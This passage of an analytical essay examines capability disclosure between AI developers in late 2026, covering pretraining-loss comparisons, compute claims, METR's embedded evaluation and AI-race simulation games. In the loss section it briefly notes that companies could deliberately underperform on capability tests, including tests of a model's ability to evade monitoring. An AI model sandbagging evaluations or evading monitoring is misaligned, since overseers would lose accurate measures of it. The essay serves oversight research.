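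For an AI company, k depends mainly on spillovers. An inspector who reads the training code could confirm that a project has stopped, but would also learn the company's methods. Confirming that the computers are idle would reveal less.

### Disclosure on condition

A competitor may be willing to reveal private information if its rival first accepts a condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), study players who can bind themselves to disclose only if the other player has made a suitable commitment. They prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can support efficient outcomes, whatever the players' private information turns out to be.

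Fearon's example of bargaining over $100 shows what this could achieve. War is worth $60 to a strong state B, but state A thinks B is probably weak and offers only $30. Suppose B can prove its strength only by showing A its battle plan, which would let A prepare and reduce the value of war to B to $20. B would keep the plan secret and fight. But if A first binds itself to offer $65 to any B that proves it is strong, whatever A learns from the proof, B shows the plan and gets $65 instead of $60. A keeps $35 instead of the $0 it could expect from war.

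The players in this theory can inspect each other's commitments, as two computer programs might by reading each other's code. Companies and governments would need a substitute, such as a third party that collects results from both sides and releases them only once it has both sets. Neither side would then risk revealing its position without learning the other's.

That still leaves the danger of openness in the one-shot race when the gap turns out to be narrow. The third party could release the results only when the gap is wide, but then both sides would infer from a refusal that they are close.

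### What outsiders can see of AI developers

In late 2026, the strongest evidence of an AI developer's capability is a released model, because anyone can test it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, estimated in October that the best model with freely downloadable weights was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

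A release also helps rivals a great deal. They can train their own models on its output, and they learn which ideas worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without spillovers from American work. That difference of about seven months reflects spillovers of every sort, including published research and theft.

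Released models also show what a company could build some time ago. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this kind of lag between internal progress and deployment makes restraint harder to sustain. In December, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

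Outsiders who see only released models may misjudge the pace of AI progress as well as the current level of capability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that progress has clearly accelerated when the internal models are included.

Guessing a developer's capability from its silence is no more reliable. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* took the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released their largest models as a strong sign that those models were disappointing. This inference, which follows the reasoning behind unravelling, may have been right at the time, but it would have been badly wrong about Mythos in the spring of 2026.

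### Pretraining loss as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a figure that companies usually keep to themselves. It measures the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its *loss* over N pieces is

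loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.819 means about 44 per cent.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more important. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough.

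Loss is attractive as a shared measure because a company can use it to show the size of a capability without revealing the method. Losses are harder to compare across companies, because companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 200, their losses per piece are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives 0.2 for both.

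Microsoft avoided the problem because it divides text the same way OpenAI does and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test passages. As thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the loss for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an unusually exact disclosure of a capability gap, but it still relies on trust, since a company that has the test passages could train on them and improve its score without improving its model. A referee that kept the passages secret could prevent this.

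Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with his own company's losses and a list of objections. The main one is that loss ignores the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

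| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This makes it hard to prove that a capability is no larger than it seems, which matters more for enforcing a speed limit than for checking a boast. Kaplan would also test the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company could deliberately underperform on some of those tests too, but having to fake several at once should make cheating harder.

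### Training compute

Outsiders have often judged models by their training computation, which they estimate from a company's chips and spending. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Anthropic have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In early 2025 the company had also corrected an overestimate by the writer Ethan Mollick, who reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

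Outsiders who overestimate the compute used to train a model will underrate the company's skill. Suppose they believe that training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶. They will underestimate the company's efficiency by a factor of three, and will be surprised by what it achieves when it does use 3 × 10²⁶.

Rivals can therefore infer from the correction that better algorithms can do work they thought required more chips, which is encouraging for a laggard that is short of chips. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing the information had a competitive downside but thought the public needed it. Some regulation applies only above 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

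The claim also creates a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. If advanced models need less computation, a country could train one on a cluster too small to attract inspectors, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post notes that the claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much computation the strongest models require.

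### Claims about AI-assisted research

Anthropic has also begun to report how much of its own research AI does, which may matter more to a rival than any current model because it affects how fast the gap between them will change. In September it said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development and contributed to more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The two figures give very different impressions of the same work, and the company decides what counts as leading it. Neither figure shows how much AI speeds up the research, so a rival cannot use them to predict how fast the gap will change.

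### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with inside access can check much more than a rival can. In September Anthropic announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it would embed evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. For a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

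METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off with an intermediary, the evaluator, who sees enough to judge the claim while the public and rivals see only the judgement.

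A company that can redact might remove unflattering material and call it confidential. The risk is smaller here because METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, and METR says that much of what it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Rivals can learn a good deal even from the redacted version. They learn that automating research speeds it up, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it accelerating further. They also learn that Anthropic has secrets that Anthropic believes would help them go faster, which gives them a reason to try to steal those secrets. Rivals may also conclude from the report that more resources will reliably bring more progress. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that belief leads competitors to cut safety.

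AI developers may adopt common standards. In a statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI companies had agreed under the White House Accords to set standards and best practices for safety, and that discussing loss as a shared measure could help them do so. However, standards for safety practices need not require anyone to measure capability.

### How rivals have reacted

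The best-documented reaction to the disclosures of late 2026 is further disclosure. OpenAI went first, without any guarantee of a reply. Microsoft then published its loss in explicit support of OpenAI, and Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" twelve days after Pachocki's article. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and thezvi had expected securities law to keep it quiet until at least 14 December. These replies show that an informal exchange can work without binding conditions. The companies were also revealing a measure that gives rivals little technical help.

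There is no public evidence yet that these disclosures changed a rival's spending or release dates. The clearer examples of such changes are older and followed products or demonstrations that rivals could examine themselves. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February, and Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope. Google, a close rival, appears to have hurried and taken less care, although the mistake was harmless.

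The response to the Chinese company DeepSeek is harder to interpret. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one on several tests, along with the weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already promised it for around that time. Anyone could test R1, but not the low training cost that DeepSeek reported. Investors took that cost as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent in a day. Microsoft and Meta reaffirmed their spending plans within the week.

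The strongest case between governments is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In July 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The New York Times reported that month that two professors who had advised the government said the match had deeply impressed Chinese politicians. Their account is testimony about a motive, and China had other reasons to invest. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he had announced Stargate, a private project to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres, six days earlier.

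We can only guess how China would respond if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would probably keep its lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This estimate concerns what Chinese companies could do, but their government might respond to a visible pause by giving them more chips or money.

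### Hype, warning or deterrence

People draw opposite conclusions from the same announcements. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also wanted Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats this as marketing. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The shares rose about 7 per cent that day, though index funds also had to buy them.

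Anthropic had already listed the postponement as a risk to investors in its share prospectus in October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. A claim that could put investors off is better evidence when a company makes it in a prospectus than when it appears in an essay.

Others take the announcements as sincere warnings. Anthropic supports a lower compute threshold, and McCandlish says the company expects it to affect Anthropic more than most rivals. METR's findings broadly agree with what the company had said about its pace. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. But a sincere warning can also be good for business, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that critics expect government intervention mainly to protect the profits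 of established firms.

The least convincing explanation of the recent disclosures is that a leader published its strength to discourage competitors. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* that Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart and Chinese ones 6 to 12 months behind Anthropic. In the patent-race models, news of success spurs a rival that is close behind. A company trying to discourage laggards would also be unlikely to tell them that they need fewer chips than they thought.

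The accusation of hype is weak for claims about capability, because outsiders can test the released models and METR has seen results from the unreleased ones. It is stronger for claims of restraint, which only the company can confirm until embedded evaluators report on them.

### Secrecy in simulated AI races

Role-playing games offer some evidence of how people handle secrets in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and could act openly or in secret. They competed to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

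Players' secrets were rarely safe, and theft of models or research methods was one of the most common events. The success of secret projects often depended on who was better at hacking. Late in the game, one alliance often led in research while the other led in hacking, so a theft could close the capability gap at the last moment. Players who had neglected security discovered too late that they had lost their lead.

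Even when all research was public, the companies almost always raced, and a published breakthrough could bring several of them to the most advanced AI in the same turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked after learning from published research or spying that the leader was close to success. These attacks resemble the preventive wars in Fearon's theory, and the facilitators came to think that preventing them often required an agreement protecting the loser's independence.

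Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one important party cheated. Players seldom made audits a priority, and companies that urged governments to take safety seriously often neglected it themselves. The facilitator offered almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and none took it.

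How often these things happened in the game is weak evidence about real races. The rules provided for secret actions and cyber attacks, which encouraged players to use them, and many of the players already worried about AI risk. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. No session compared secrecy with openness while holding everything else equal.

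The facilitators noticed that a build-up of conventional military power seemed to cause less instability than a build-up of hacking power. They suggest this may be because rivals could see the conventional build-up but often could not see the growth in hacking power.
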